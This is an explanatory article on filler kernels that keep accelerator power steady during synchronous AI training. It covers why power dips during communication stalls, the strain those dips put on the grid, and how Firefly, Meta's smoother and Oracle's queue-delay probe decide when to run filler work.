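# Filler kernels that keep accelerator power steady during synchronous AI training

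## Why does the power draw of synchronous training rise and fall?

A filler kernel is a small program that an accelerator runs only to draw power while a training job waits. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of modern AI, and a kernel is a program that runs on one. Using electricity this way makes sense only because companies train large AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators that compute at the same time, pause together to exchange data and then resume, often about once a second. The whole building's electricity demand falls during each pause and recovers afterwards. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, documents these swings with production data and tests filler as one remedy.

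### One iteration

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps called iterations. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and starts each iteration with its own share of the training examples. In the forward pass, the GPU runs those examples through the layers from first to last to make predictions. In the backward pass, it goes from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the error in the predictions would change if that parameter changed slightly.

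Each GPU's gradients reflect only the examples it has seen, so the GPUs have to pool their gradients. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums or averages the gradients across all GPUs and gives each GPU the result. Each GPU then applies the same update to its parameters, and the next iteration starts. The all-reduce is the most familiar collective communication, meaning a data exchange that involves every participating accelerator. No GPU can complete an all-reduce until all of them have contributed. In synchronous training, every accelerator must finish its share of an iteration before any can start the next, so the slowest machine sets the speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that one overheating GPU or congested link holds back the whole run.

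The forward and backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which keep the GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, at or near full load. As a result, the GPU draws close to its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the chip and its cooling are designed for. It can exceed TDP for about 50 milliseconds at a time, as long as its average power over a second stays within TDP. When the computation ends, the GPU waits for the all-reduce to finish. During this wait, called the communication stall, its tensor cores have little or nothing to multiply, so its power drops.

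Estimates of how far the power drops vary. Choukse and colleagues put it close to idle power. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, a Stanford paper on power hardware for server racks, report a near-instantaneous fall of 80% for NVIDIA's H100. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) notes that a communicating GPU still draws more power than an idle one, and Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average reduction of only 30%, based on earlier measurements. Much of this spread probably comes from differences between training jobs, since a GPU that keeps some computation going during the exchange dips less than one that stops computing. The length of the drop also varies. Ko and Zhu assume that the computing phase fills 55–80% of each cycle, whereas some mixture-of-experts models,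 which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, can spend more than half of each iteration communicating.

Engineers already overlap communication with computation as far as the order of the work allows. The backward pass produces the last layers' gradients first, so the GPUs can exchange those while still working on the earlier layers. But the first layer's gradients appear only at the very end, and the next forward pass needs that layer's updated parameters first, so some waiting remains between iterations. Choukse and colleagues report that most jobs that split the data across GPUs keep a significant synchronization step at this point, even with dedicated hardware for moving data in the background. Asynchronous training would remove the shared wait by letting GPUs proceed with slightly out-of-date parameters, but it would reduce accuracy and make convergence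 less reliable.

Power also drops when the GPUs idle while a job periodically writes a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which it can restart after a failure. Faults and restarts cause similar drops at unpredictable times, and when the job ends, the whole load disappears at once.

### From one chip to a whole building

If the power draw of *N* machines fluctuates independently, each by an amount *a*, the rises and falls mostly cancel and the total fluctuates by roughly √*N* × *a*. An ordinary cloud data centre behaves like this: it runs millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and its total draw changes over minutes or hours. In synchronous training, the all-reduce makes all GPUs leave the computing phase together, so the total swings by the full *N* × *a*.

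Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, or 700 W and 140 W per GPU. When the GPUs switch phases together, the job's power draw swings by 28 MW. If they paused independently, the square-root rule would give a fluctuation of around 0.1 MW.

Meta reported swings of this size in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). Tens of thousands of GPUs raised or lowered their power together, causing instant fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" across the data centre. Meta listed waits for collective communications and checkpoints, and the start and end of the job, among the causes, and called the problem an ongoing one for larger models. Choukse and colleagues expect swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts as clusters grow. The swing is proportionally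 smaller at the building's meter than at the chip because cooling and other equipment keep running. In the GB200 server, for instance, GPUs account for a little over half of the provisioned power.

The frequency of the swings matters to the grid as much as their size. A job's cadence is the rate at which its iterations repeat, often about once a second, or 1 hertz (Hz). It depends on the model, the hardware and how engineers divide the work. Ko and Zhu use a range of 0.5–1.5 Hz, while the largest dips in the rack trace that Jensen and colleagues reproduce come about 22 seconds apart. Choukse and colleagues analysed a production trace from racks of H100 GPUs and found that most of the energy of the swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

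That the energy covers a band has a mathematical reason. Any repeating signal is a sum of smooth waves at its own frequency and at whole multiples of it, the harmonics. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, treat the load as a square wave that alternates between a high and a low level. If *S* is half the distance between the two levels and *D* the share of each cycle that the load spends at the high one, the harmonic with number *h* has the amplitude

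*A*(*h*) = (4*S* / π*h*) × |sin(π*hD*)|

If the 28 MW swing above repeats once a second and computation fills 70% of the cycle, the formula gives waves of about 14 MW at 1 Hz, 8.5 MW at 2 Hz and 1.8 MW at 3 Hz. In real traces, iterations vary in length and the power does not jump cleanly between two levels, which spreads each wave over neighbouring frequencies.

### What the grid can bear

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When demand changes faster than the generators can follow, voltage and frequency drift out of their narrow permitted ranges. According to Jensen and colleagues, fast gas turbines can change their output by 10–20 MW per minute. Such a turbine would need more than a minute to follow a 28 MW drop that the training job reverses within a second.

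Utilities therefore restrict how a large customer's demand may change. The terms vary by utility, but Choukse and colleagues describe a common pattern. The utility caps the load's ramp rate, how fast it rises or falls, in megawatts per second. It also sets a dynamic range, the band within which the load may fluctuate over short periods without counting as a ramp; their example is 10 MW for a job that draws 100 MW. Finally, it limits the share of the fluctuation's total energy that may fall at critical frequencies, for instance to 20% across the range from 0.1 to 20 Hz. A load can stay within its dynamic range and still break the frequency limit if its small fluctuations repeat at a critical frequency.

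That last limit exists because of resonance. A grid consists largely of heavy spinning machines connected by long lines, and like a weight on a spring it has natural frequencies at which it tends to sway. Below 1 Hz, whole regions can sway against each other across long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators or units within one power plant sway against each other. From around 7 Hz upwards, the shafts of individual turbines twist, and prolonged twisting can fatigue the metal until a shaft fails. A single large step in demand also sets off these motions, but friction and control systems damp them out. A load that rises and falls in time with the motion adds energy on every cycle. Ko and Zhu call this persistent forcing and distinguish it from the one-off ramps that most earlier studies of data centres had examined.

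Krajacic and colleagues calculate the grid's response at each harmonic by multiplying the harmonic's amplitude by the grid's sensitivity at that frequency, which peaks at weakly damped natural frequencies. A modest power swing near one of these peaks can therefore disturb the grid more than a large swing at a frequency where the grid is less sensitive, and the same data centre can be harmless at one site and cause problems at another. In their simulations, some swings were large enough to make the oscillation grow without limit, even though the grids were stable against small disturbances. Two data centres whose power draw rises and falls in step can reinforce or partly cancel each other's effects, depending on their locations.

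Most of this still comes from modelling. The usual example of a real oscillation is from January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation in the eastern grid with a swing of about 200 MW until operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues write that it caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same event, attribute it to a load oscillating at 0.25 Hz and say that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. The two accounts conflict, and neither involves a data centre. The emergencies that data centres have caused came from single, sudden changes in load. In July 2024, for example, a fault on a transmission line led 1.5 GW of data centres in Northern Virginia to disconnect at once. There is less evidence that repeated swings cause trouble, though Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres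 to oscillations near 1 Hz.

Regulators have begun to act without waiting for better evidence, which gives operators of training clusters a growing legal reason, on top of the engineering one, to flatten their power draw. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grid, has issued its highest-level alert on computational loads, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. NERC had found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data centre load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that in July 2026 the US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads by the end of the year. NERC had told FERC of "significant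 oscillations that occur in seconds". *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, each sent FERC a proposal in November.

### The dips as a sign of training

The dips also interest people with no stake in the grid. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrict the training of powerful AI models but leave inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests, largely free. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic.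 Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by their estimate took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the limit. People could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

A rule of this kind is of little use unless someone can check it. The operator runs the computers, and the verifier is an outside party that checks what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that the declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. For Scher and colleagues, monitoring chips starts with finding out whether they are running inference on existing models or training new ones. One of three illustrative goals in MIRI's *Summary*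 (2026) of an earlier report on verification is to check that known chips are not doing large-scale training. Counting chips is not enough to establish this, because the same chips in the same building can do both inference and training.

A power meter could help a verifier tell whether chips are running synchronous training or inference. The operator controls the chips and their monitoring software and could falsify what they report, but the verifier can own a meter clamped around the building's supply cable. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among six possible layers of verification, but warn that they still pose unsolved technical problems. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for agreements and found that four included devices outside the chip, a class that includes power meters. The verifier would look for the regular rise and fall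 in power that synchronous training produces and that inference, which serves many unrelated requests, should lack. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation that a detector can pick out this pattern. Such a detector responds to a repeating schedule, so other work with a similar cycle can also set it off. Filler kernels fill in the dips in this pattern, so an operator who runs them to protect the grid also weakens the signal that a verifier would look for.

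## What does a filler kernel compute, and how does it share the chip with training?

A filler kernel has to draw the power that training stops drawing whenever the GPU waits. Ko and Zhu assume that computation takes up 55–80% of each training iteration, so if iterations repeat once a second, each wait lasts only 0.2 to 0.45 seconds. The kernel should therefore draw a lot of power, start and stop almost at once, and have no intermediate results to save for later. It should also use as little as possible of the GPU memory, GPU compute units and server CPU cores that the training job needs.

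### Why matrix multiplication

Training draws the most power when the tensor cores are busy, so the obvious filler is a matrix multiplication whose result nobody uses. Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about 2*N*³ arithmetic operations on 2*N*² input numbers, so the GPU uses each number about *N* times. Large matrices therefore keep the tensor cores busy, while a kernel that does little arithmetic per number spends much of its time waiting for memory.

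Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, measured this effect on the GB200, the GPU used in an 83,000-GPU Meta cluster. They multiplied matrices of different shapes under several power limits. Below about 1,500 operations per byte of input, raising the power limit did not speed up the multiplication, which suggests that such multiplications do not draw the chip's full power. For square *N* × *N* matrices of one-byte numbers, the operations per byte of input equal *N*, so the matrices would need roughly 1,500 rows and columns to reach that point.

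A multiplication of large matrices can still occupy the chip when training resumes, because a kernel that has started normally runs to its end. Doubling *N* multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the memory by four. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, by engineers at the cloud provider Oracle, describes a filler of short, dense multiplications, which they prefer because it starts and stops cleanly.

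The operator also needs a way to choose how much power the filler draws. Jensen and colleagues built a simple version to compare with their hardware, and calibrated it on an old Titan X GPU. Their program multiplies matrices for a share *d* of each short time window and sleeps for the rest. They measured the average power at different values of *d* and found a nearly straight line:

*P*(*d*) ≈ *ad* + *b*

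To produce a target power *P*, the filler runs for a share of time *d* = (*P* − *b*) / *a*, limited to the range 0 to 1. For a GPU that draws 140 W at rest and 700 W at full load, *b* is 140 W and *a* is 560 W, so the filler would run half the time to hold 420 W.

Jensen and colleagues used the same program to gradually raise power over about 30 seconds before the first training step and lower it after the last. They also used it during checkpoints, when one of their two GPUs saved the model and its power dropped. The other GPU, which was waiting for the save to finish, ran enough filler to keep their combined power near its normal level.

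### Useful work or dummy work

Choukse and colleagues considered using a useful low-priority job as the filler but chose artificial work instead. The GPU would have to save a useful job's state when training resumes and restore it at the next gap, which would delay the recovery of the power draw and slow the training job. If the low-priority job held 10 GB of state and the link to the server's memory carried 50 GB per second, loading the state would take 0.2 seconds, as long as the shortest gap in the range above. Leaving the state on the GPU would avoid the copying but take 10 GB of memory away from training for the whole run.

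Artificial work avoids these problems but wastes energy. For a 30 MW cluster, Jensen and colleagues calculate that wasting 5% of the electricity costs over $1.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ardestani and colleagues write that data centres and accelerators cost far more than electricity, so a filler that wastes power but barely slows training can be cheaper than a useful job that slows it more. Oracle's engineers think useful work would be ideal, but they consider even a 5% slowdown too expensive on a run lasting hundreds of days.

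Filler wastes computing time as well as electricity, because a GPU that waits for a third of every iteration could do a good deal of other work in that time. Some schedulers recover part of it by fitting other work into the gaps of a training job. Jensen and colleagues note that this reduces some of the power swings, but that the effect depends on how the job is built and that checkpoints and faults still cause drops in power. Filler that only draws power is easier to fit to whatever gap appears.

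### Firefly

Firefly, the filler that Choukse and colleagues built, runs as a separate process beside the training job. On NVIDIA GPUs, each process normally has its own context, which holds its memory addresses, its kernels and its queues of pending work. Liu, Cui and colleagues explain in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) that the GPU switches between contexts in time slices, so kernels from different processes never run at the same moment. Under this arrangement, a filler would occupy the whole chip during its time slices, even if training had work ready.

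Firefly uses NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), software that lets several processes run on one GPU at the same time. An MPS server process merges the queues of its client processes into one shared context. The GPU can then start kernels from the training job and the filler together, and the filler can use compute units that training leaves empty.

On each GPU, the training job and Firefly both connect to the MPS server. About once every millisecond, a monitoring program on the host CPU reads counters that record how busy the GPU is. When activity falls below a preset level, Firefly launches a series of matrix multiplications, scaled to the power the operator wants. It pauses at intervals to check whether training has resumed, and stops if it has. Choukse and colleagues report that Firefly could raise the GPU's power to as much as 100% of TDP.

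The filler also needs its own queue, because the GPU runs the work within a queue in order. Jensen and colleagues ran into this problem with barriers, points that no process passes until all have reached them. A barrier from NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, blocks every kernel behind it in the GPU's queue, including filler. For checkpoints they switched to Gloo, a library whose barriers run on the CPU, and kept NCCL for training traffic.

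NVIDIA's documentation page *When to Use MPS* describes two settings that could restrain a filler. The operator can cap the share of the GPU's threads that a client process may use, but this does not reserve anything for other clients, and kernels from the filler and training may still run on the same compute unit. The operator can also lower a client's priority, but NVIDIA describes priority as a hint to its driver that does not guarantee which kernel runs first. Because neither setting ensures that training goes first, Firefly has to yield to training on its own. Choukse and colleagues list faster priority scheduling in the GPU among the improvements they want.

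### Meta's smoother

Ardestani and colleagues' smoother for Meta's cluster runs all the time, whereas Firefly starts when activity drops. It works at the level of the GPU's compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and does not use ordinary matrix multiplications that read their inputs from memory. Each streaming multiprocessor runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps.

On every streaming multiprocessor, the smoother sends a continuous stream of tensor-core instructions to a fixed, configurable number of warps. The warps generate input numbers in registers, the small, fast storage inside the multiprocessor. The tensor cores multiply these numbers, and the results are discarded. If the smoother's instructions take longer than usual on one multiprocessor, a sign that training is using it, the smoother stops running there and continues on the others.

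This smoother draws nearly 800 W per GPU, a little over three-quarters of the 1,020 W limit Meta set for each GPU in the cluster. That limit is below the GB200's maximum of 1,200 W.

Meta's smoother keeps its data only in registers, not in the GPU's main memory or cache. During a communication stall, the all-reduce is reading gradients from main memory and writing the sums back. A filler that fetched large matrices from the same memory would compete with the all-reduce and could prolong the stall. It would also push training data out of the cache, the smaller and faster store between main memory and the compute units, so the next training kernels would have to load that data again.

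Ardestani and colleagues do not mention MPS. Users turn on the smoother with a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. This suggests that the smoother may load with the training software and run in the same process. It would then not need MPS, because work in different queues of one process can overlap without it, as Liu and colleagues note.

### What sharing costs

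Even a careful filler takes resources from training. Firefly needs GPU memory and compute. Under MPS, the storage for each client's context grows with the number of threads the client may use, so capping the filler's threads saves some memory. Firefly's monitoring also takes up many CPU cores and part of the bandwidth between the CPU and the GPU. Choukse and colleagues warn that this overhead could become very burdensome as training jobs need more CPU work themselves. Oracle dedicates one small, high-priority CPU thread to each GPU.

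The filler and the training job also share the GPU's power limit, so any filler still running when training resumes uses part of that limit and can force the chip to lower its clock speed. Both teams still report slowdowns of only a few per cent. Choukse and colleagues credit MPS for this, since Firefly's pauses to check for training themselves slow the job somewhat. Ardestani and colleagues credit the way Meta's smoother withdraws from busy compute units.

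A less visible drawback of MPS is that a fault in one process can force the other to exit. The clients have separate address spaces, so the filler cannot simply overwrite the training job's data, but they share one context, which a fatal fault can destroy. According to NVIDIA, if a bug makes the filler read an address that does not exist, MPS reports the fault to every client on that GPU without identifying which one caused it, and all of them have to exit. The MPS server accepts no new clients until they have gone, and then it builds a new context.

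In synchronous training, losing one GPU stops the whole job, which has to restart from its last checkpoint. If a filler caused a fatal fault once per million GPU-hours, a job on 83,000 GPUs would fail about every 12 hours. Each failure would also cause the sudden loss of load that the filler is meant to prevent. Stopping the filler while it still has unfinished work on the GPU is also risky. NVIDIA warns that ending a client this way can cause hangs, failures or corrupted data in the other clients.

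How often a filler would cause such a fault depends partly on what it does. Liu and colleagues sorted GPU faults into 19 scenarios and traced how each one spreads under MPS. Most of the scenarios involve memory, and they cite a study of more than 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s in which 94% of all faults were memory faults. A filler that computes only in registers, like Meta's, has little opportunity to cause a memory fault. It can still fail in other ways, such as by executing an illegal instruction, and if it runs inside the training process, a fault that crashes the filler also crashes training, even without MPS.

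Liu and colleagues developed partial remedies for faults that spread between processes. They changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that a faulty memory access goes to a harmless dummy page, after which the driver ends only the process at fault. In tests on A6000 and H100 GPUs, this contained every memory fault that an ordinary program could trigger and that would otherwise have spread. Faults inside the compute units are harder to contain because NVIDIA's closed firmware handles them. For those, they keep a standby process ready, which restored the earlier throughput in 355 milliseconds in one test.

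NVIDIA has also added fault isolation to MPS, starting with driver version r610, for clients that each have a fixed set of compute units. This doesn't suit a filler well, because training could never use the filler's units, even at full load. Choukse and colleagues put separate failure domains first in their list of improvements.

### Who has to cooperate

Cloud providers have to answer to the utility for power swings, but they often cannot install a filler by themselves. Most large providers give a customer's virtual machine direct access to the GPU, so the customer decides what runs on it. Choukse and colleagues conclude that a filler like Firefly requires close collaboration between provider and customer, which may be difficult to arrange, and that it may need new tuning whenever the training job changes.

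By default, an MPS server accepts only processes from the user account it runs under. NVIDIA offers a multi-user mode, but it removes the isolation between users. The easiest arrangement is therefore for the customer to run the provider's filler under the customer's own account. This requires some trust in the provider's code, because a fault in it can disrupt the training job.

Customers have a reason to agree. Oracle's engineers write that operators often cap GPU power until they are confident that a job's power draw behaves well, which means higher prices or lower performance for customers. They also write that any lasting solution would involve the GPU vendor and the utility.

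Meta owns the data centre and runs the training job, so it can settle most of this internally. Even so, Ardestani and colleagues rejected a filler that the training software would trigger at the right moments, because it would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the framework the training code runs on. A smoother that anyone can switch on with one variable requires much less work from the engineers who write that code. For cloud providers without such control, Choukse and colleagues suggest that the GPU vendor build the filler into the chip's firmware, close to the scheduler and the activity counters, so that the provider would depend less on the customer.

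## How does the software know when to start and stop?

A filler kernel should start as soon as training leaves the GPU idle and stop as soon as training needs it again. If the filler starts late, power draw stays low in the meantime, and if it stops late, it slows the training job. How well a filler works therefore depends largely on its reaction lag, the time between a change in the training job and the filler's response.

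### What a slow reaction costs

Suppose each iteration has 700 ms of computation followed by a 300 ms communication stall, and the filler starts and stops late by the same amount. With a lag of 5 ms, the filler misses the first 5 ms of the stall (1.7%) and overlaps the first 5 ms of the next iteration's computation. With a lag of 100 ms, it misses a third of the stall and overlaps 100 ms of computation.

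The overlap slows training more when the filler occupies more of the chip. If the filler takes half, training runs at half speed until the filler stops. The 5 ms lag then delays each iteration by 2.5 ms, or 0.25%. The 100 ms lag delays it by 50 ms, or 5%, a slowdown that Oracle's engineers consider too large for a long run.

The missed part of the stall leaves a notch in the power draw. A shorter lag makes the notch narrower but no shallower, because the GPU falls to its communication power and stays there until the filler starts. The notch also returns in every iteration, so the power draw still contains waves at the cadence and its multiples. Consider again the job on 50,000 GPUs whose draw swings by 28 MW, now with this 1-second iteration. If the filler restores full power as soon as it runs, the square-wave formula from the first section gives these values:

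| Reaction lag | Unfilled time per iteration | Wave at 1 Hz | Wave at 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 300 ms | 14 MW | 1.8 MW |
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 5.5 MW | 4.8 MW |
| 5 ms | 5 ms | 0.3 MW | 0.3 MW |

With the 100 ms lag, the wave at 3 Hz is more than twice as large as with no filler. The full 300 ms dip lasts almost exactly one cycle of a 3 Hz wave, so most of its effect at that frequency cancels out, but the effect of a 100 ms notch does not. A slow filler can therefore reduce the disturbance to the grid at one frequency and increase it at another.

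Real notches are less sharp than these. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks are a few milliseconds apart even in synchronous training, which would blur a 5 ms notch across the building but hardly change a 100 ms one. Jensen and colleagues estimate that capacitors and inductors of practical size can also smooth dips of up to about 50 ms. A later section covers whether a meter outside the building can still detect what remains.

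Lag matters more when iterations are short. At the fastest rate Kimpson and colleagues simulate, a job completes 1.5 iterations per second and computes for 80% of the time, so each stall lasts only 133 ms. A filler with a 100 ms lag would miss three-quarters of each stall.

### Triggering the filler from the training software

Choukse and colleagues rejected using the communication library to start the filler, even though every iteration ends with an all-reduce. The GPU's power falls when several compute kernels end, and a communication kernel may start well before or after that. GPUs begin exchanging the last layers' gradients while they are still computing those of earlier layers, so a filler that started with the first exchange would run on top of the rest of the backward pass. The CPU also queues work for the GPU ahead of time, so the training program can call the library before the GPU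 reaches that point in the queue.

Some drops in power involve no call to the library. Jensen and colleagues recorded a training job on H100 GPUs in which a computation fault occurred after about 400 seconds. Scaled up to a 40 MW cluster, the drop in power would be 193.7 MW per second. At that rate, a filler that reacts within 5 ms would start after the load had dropped by about 1 MW, and one that takes 100 ms would start after a drop of 19 MW, provided that the filler survived the fault. Jensen and colleagues note that a filler schedule could hardly account for such an event.

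A schedule is enough for events that the training program plans itself. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, the two GPUs exchanged data over a fast direct link, so only the checkpoints caused dips during training, and the training loop could call the filler at the right time. A job that stalls on the network in every iteration needs a more general trigger. Meta could have added one to PyTorch but considered the changes too intrusive.

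Google has built such a trigger into the compiler for its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A compiler translates a model's operations into chip instructions before the job runs, so it can find the synchronization points in advance. According to *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025), Google's compiler looks for workload signatures that accompany power swings, such as synchronization flags. The software then balances the activity of the chip's main compute blocks around those flags so that the blocks' use changes less abruptly.

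Google compared the same workload with and without this method, measuring the system's total power and the temperature of the hottest spot on one chip. The method reduced power swings by nearly 50% and temperature swings from about 20 °C to about 10 °C. With careful tuning, it lengthened training steps by less than 1% and raised average power slightly. Gan and Ranganathan do not say how much of the balancing comes from dummy work and how much from rearranging useful work. The rise in average power suggests that the chip does at least some extra work, though rearranging alone could also change its efficiency.

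Google's method leaves half of the power swing in place, so it flattens power less than a filler that reaches full power within milliseconds. It also did not yet cover the start and end of a job, where Google was considering a similar approach. But the software needs no sensor to find the stall, so it has no measurement lag. Google can do this because it controls the chip, the compiler and the data centre, whereas a cloud provider has to infer the state of a customer's training job from the outside.

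### Why standard readings come too late

The simplest outside signal is the power reading that every data centre GPU already provides. Choukse and colleagues report that NVIDIA's GPUs offer power and activity readings with delays between 1 and 100 ms. The faster readings are less reliable, and they consider the reliable 100 ms counters too slow. A load that swings at 20 Hz, the highest frequency in their example of a utility's limits, completes a cycle every 50 ms, so a filler would have to start every 50 ms. If a counter averages over 100 ms, each reading covers two full cycles, so the readings are all the same and don't show the swing.

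Swings at 1 Hz do show up in such readings, but late. Suppose a counter publishes the GPU's average activity every 100 ms, and the filler starts when a reading falls below half. If the stall begins in the first half of an interval, the reading at the end of that interval is low enough to start the filler. If it begins in the second half, the GPU was busy for most of the interval, so the filler has to wait for the next reading. The lag is therefore between 50 and 150 ms and averages 100 ms, which matches the slow case in the example above, not counting the time the filler takes to start.

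The delay varies with the chip and the software. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) ran a load that switched rapidly on and off on more than 70 GPUs and measured how long each reading from NVIDIA's monitoring tool stayed the same. The reading changed about every 20 ms on the V100 and every 101 ms on the newer A100. NVIDIA added a power reading that is not averaged in a May 2023 driver update. This reading still refreshes only about ten times per second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents a separate measuring device.

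The average power reading on AMD's GPUs also lags. In tests with loads that jumped between idle and full power, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found that the reading took a few seconds to show the whole jump, because the chip's firmware smooths it. A job with one-second iterations would never appear to reach either idle or full power. The chips also have an energy counter that refreshes about every millisecond, and a program could calculate power from the change between two readings. But reading and logging many sensors on each GPU took so long that the monitoring software could not keep up.

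GPU activity counters, which record how busy the GPU's units are, are little better when read through the standard tools. NVIDIA's data centre monitoring software samples them once per second by default and can sample no more often than every 100 ms. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a different NVIDIA interface with the same minimum interval. The hardware behind this interface counts continuously, so it misses no burst of activity, but software can read only the average between two samples. These tools suit their usual purpose of monitoring many machines over hours, for which a complete average is more useful than a fast reading.

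The delay is longer for measurements taken further from the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that in Meta's racks, a metering chip in the power supply sends a measurement every 100 ms, a second chip averages these over one second, and the monitoring system collects the result every few seconds. They considered using this kind of data to start the filler but found its time resolution too low. Jensen and colleagues put the delay for rack measurements at up to a second, which is longer than the whole stall in the example.

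### Firefly pauses to look

Choukse and colleagues avoid most of this delay because Firefly reads the GPU's activity counters every millisecond, so it can start within a few milliseconds after the training kernels end.

Knowing when to stop is harder because the counters measure activity across the whole GPU and don't separate it by process. While Firefly is running, the GPU is busy whether or not training has resumed. Firefly therefore pauses at intervals and reads the counters again. It resumes if activity stays low. High activity during a pause must come from the training job, so Firefly stays off until the next drop.

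Running the filler longer between pauses keeps it on for more of the stall, but lets it overlap training for longer after the stall ends. Choukse and colleagues do not publish Firefly's settings, but suppose each pause lasts 1 ms, the time of one reading. If the filler runs for 4 ms between pauses, it is off for a fifth of the stall and overlaps training by at most 4 ms. If it runs for 19 ms, it is off for only a twentieth of the stall but can overlap training by up to 19 ms. These overlap times exclude the time that a matrix multiplication already in progress needs to finish.

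Choukse and colleagues put Firefly's total slowdown below 5%, which could still add several days to a run lasting hundreds of days. They suggest reducing the slowdown by predicting when the next computing or communicating phase will start, so that the filler depends less on measurement.

A simple timer would predict stalls badly. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues adopt from Ko and Zhu, the length of an iteration varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 10%. A 1-second iteration would then typically end about 100 ms early or late, so a filler on a fixed schedule would do no better than one using the slow counters. Iteration lengths may vary less in real jobs than in this model, which Ko and Zhu built for studying the grid. But Kimpson and colleagues cite work reporting that hardware problems in production can cut a job's throughput by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.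 A useful predictor would have to follow the job, for example by learning which kernels usually run just before a stall, and correct its forecast in each iteration.

### Oracle measures the queue

Oracle's method avoids the pauses by measuring delay instead of activity. A small program repeatedly sends the GPU a kernel that does almost nothing, in a low-priority queue, and records the time from launch to completion. The kernel runs almost at once on an idle GPU but has to wait behind other work on a busy one. Oracle calls the average of these times Average Elapsed Time (AET) and uses it to measure how crowded the GPU is.

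The control program compares AET with two thresholds. If AET is below the lower threshold, the GPU is idle and the program starts filler. If AET is between the thresholds, the program changes nothing. If AET is above the upper threshold, filler and training are competing for the GPU, and the program stops the filler at once.

The middle zone makes pauses unnecessary. When the filler runs alone, its own kernels delay the probe and push AET out of the idle zone. With a single threshold, the program would treat this rise as the return of training and switch the filler off, then detect an idle GPU and switch the filler on again. With two thresholds, the program stops the filler only when the combined load of filler and training pushes AET past the upper one. It doesn't need to identify which job is delaying the probe, as long as two jobs delay it measurably more than one.

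A single probe is too noisy to act on, because its duration also depends on the CPU, the driver and other traffic between the CPU and GPU. An idle GPU may lower its clock speed, which slows the probe even though nothing is competing with it. Oracle's program adjusts for the clock speed and averages a batch of probes for each sample. In Oracle's plots, samples of 150 probes are visibly steadier than samples of 50.

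Larger batches take longer, particularly on a busy GPU, where each probe has to wait. Oracle therefore limits the wait. In its example, an AET of about 20 microseconds (µs) already indicates competition, so the program stops waiting for any probe after 25 µs and records it as having reached the limit. The exact time no longer matters, because the filler has to stop in any case. A sample of 100 probes then takes at most

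100 × 25 µs = 2.5 ms

The program then smooths the samples with a moving average that gives more weight to recent ones, with an effective window of about five samples. Oracle states that a change still shows up within about two samples, or 5 ms, which is plausible even though five samples can take 12.5 ms. Under the usual formula for such an average, a window of five gives the newest sample a weight of one third. After a sudden change, the average is therefore a third of the way to the new value after one sample and five-ninths of the way after two. Two samples are enough if the threshold lies about halfway between the old and new values, but a threshold closer to the new value would take longer to reach.

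On an idle GPU, the probes return sooner and a sample takes less than 2.5 ms, so the filler may start faster than it stops. A lag of 5 ms is short enough for the rack's electrical components to smooth out much of the notch.

AET measures waiting rather than power, so it can miss some drops in power. A GPU can have a full queue and still draw moderate power, for instance if its kernels spend most of their time waiting for memory. The probe would then show the GPU as busy, and the filler would stay off even though the power had dropped. Oracle checks the resulting power against slower, direct readings and sometimes combines AET with clock speeds and power limits to predict power draw better.

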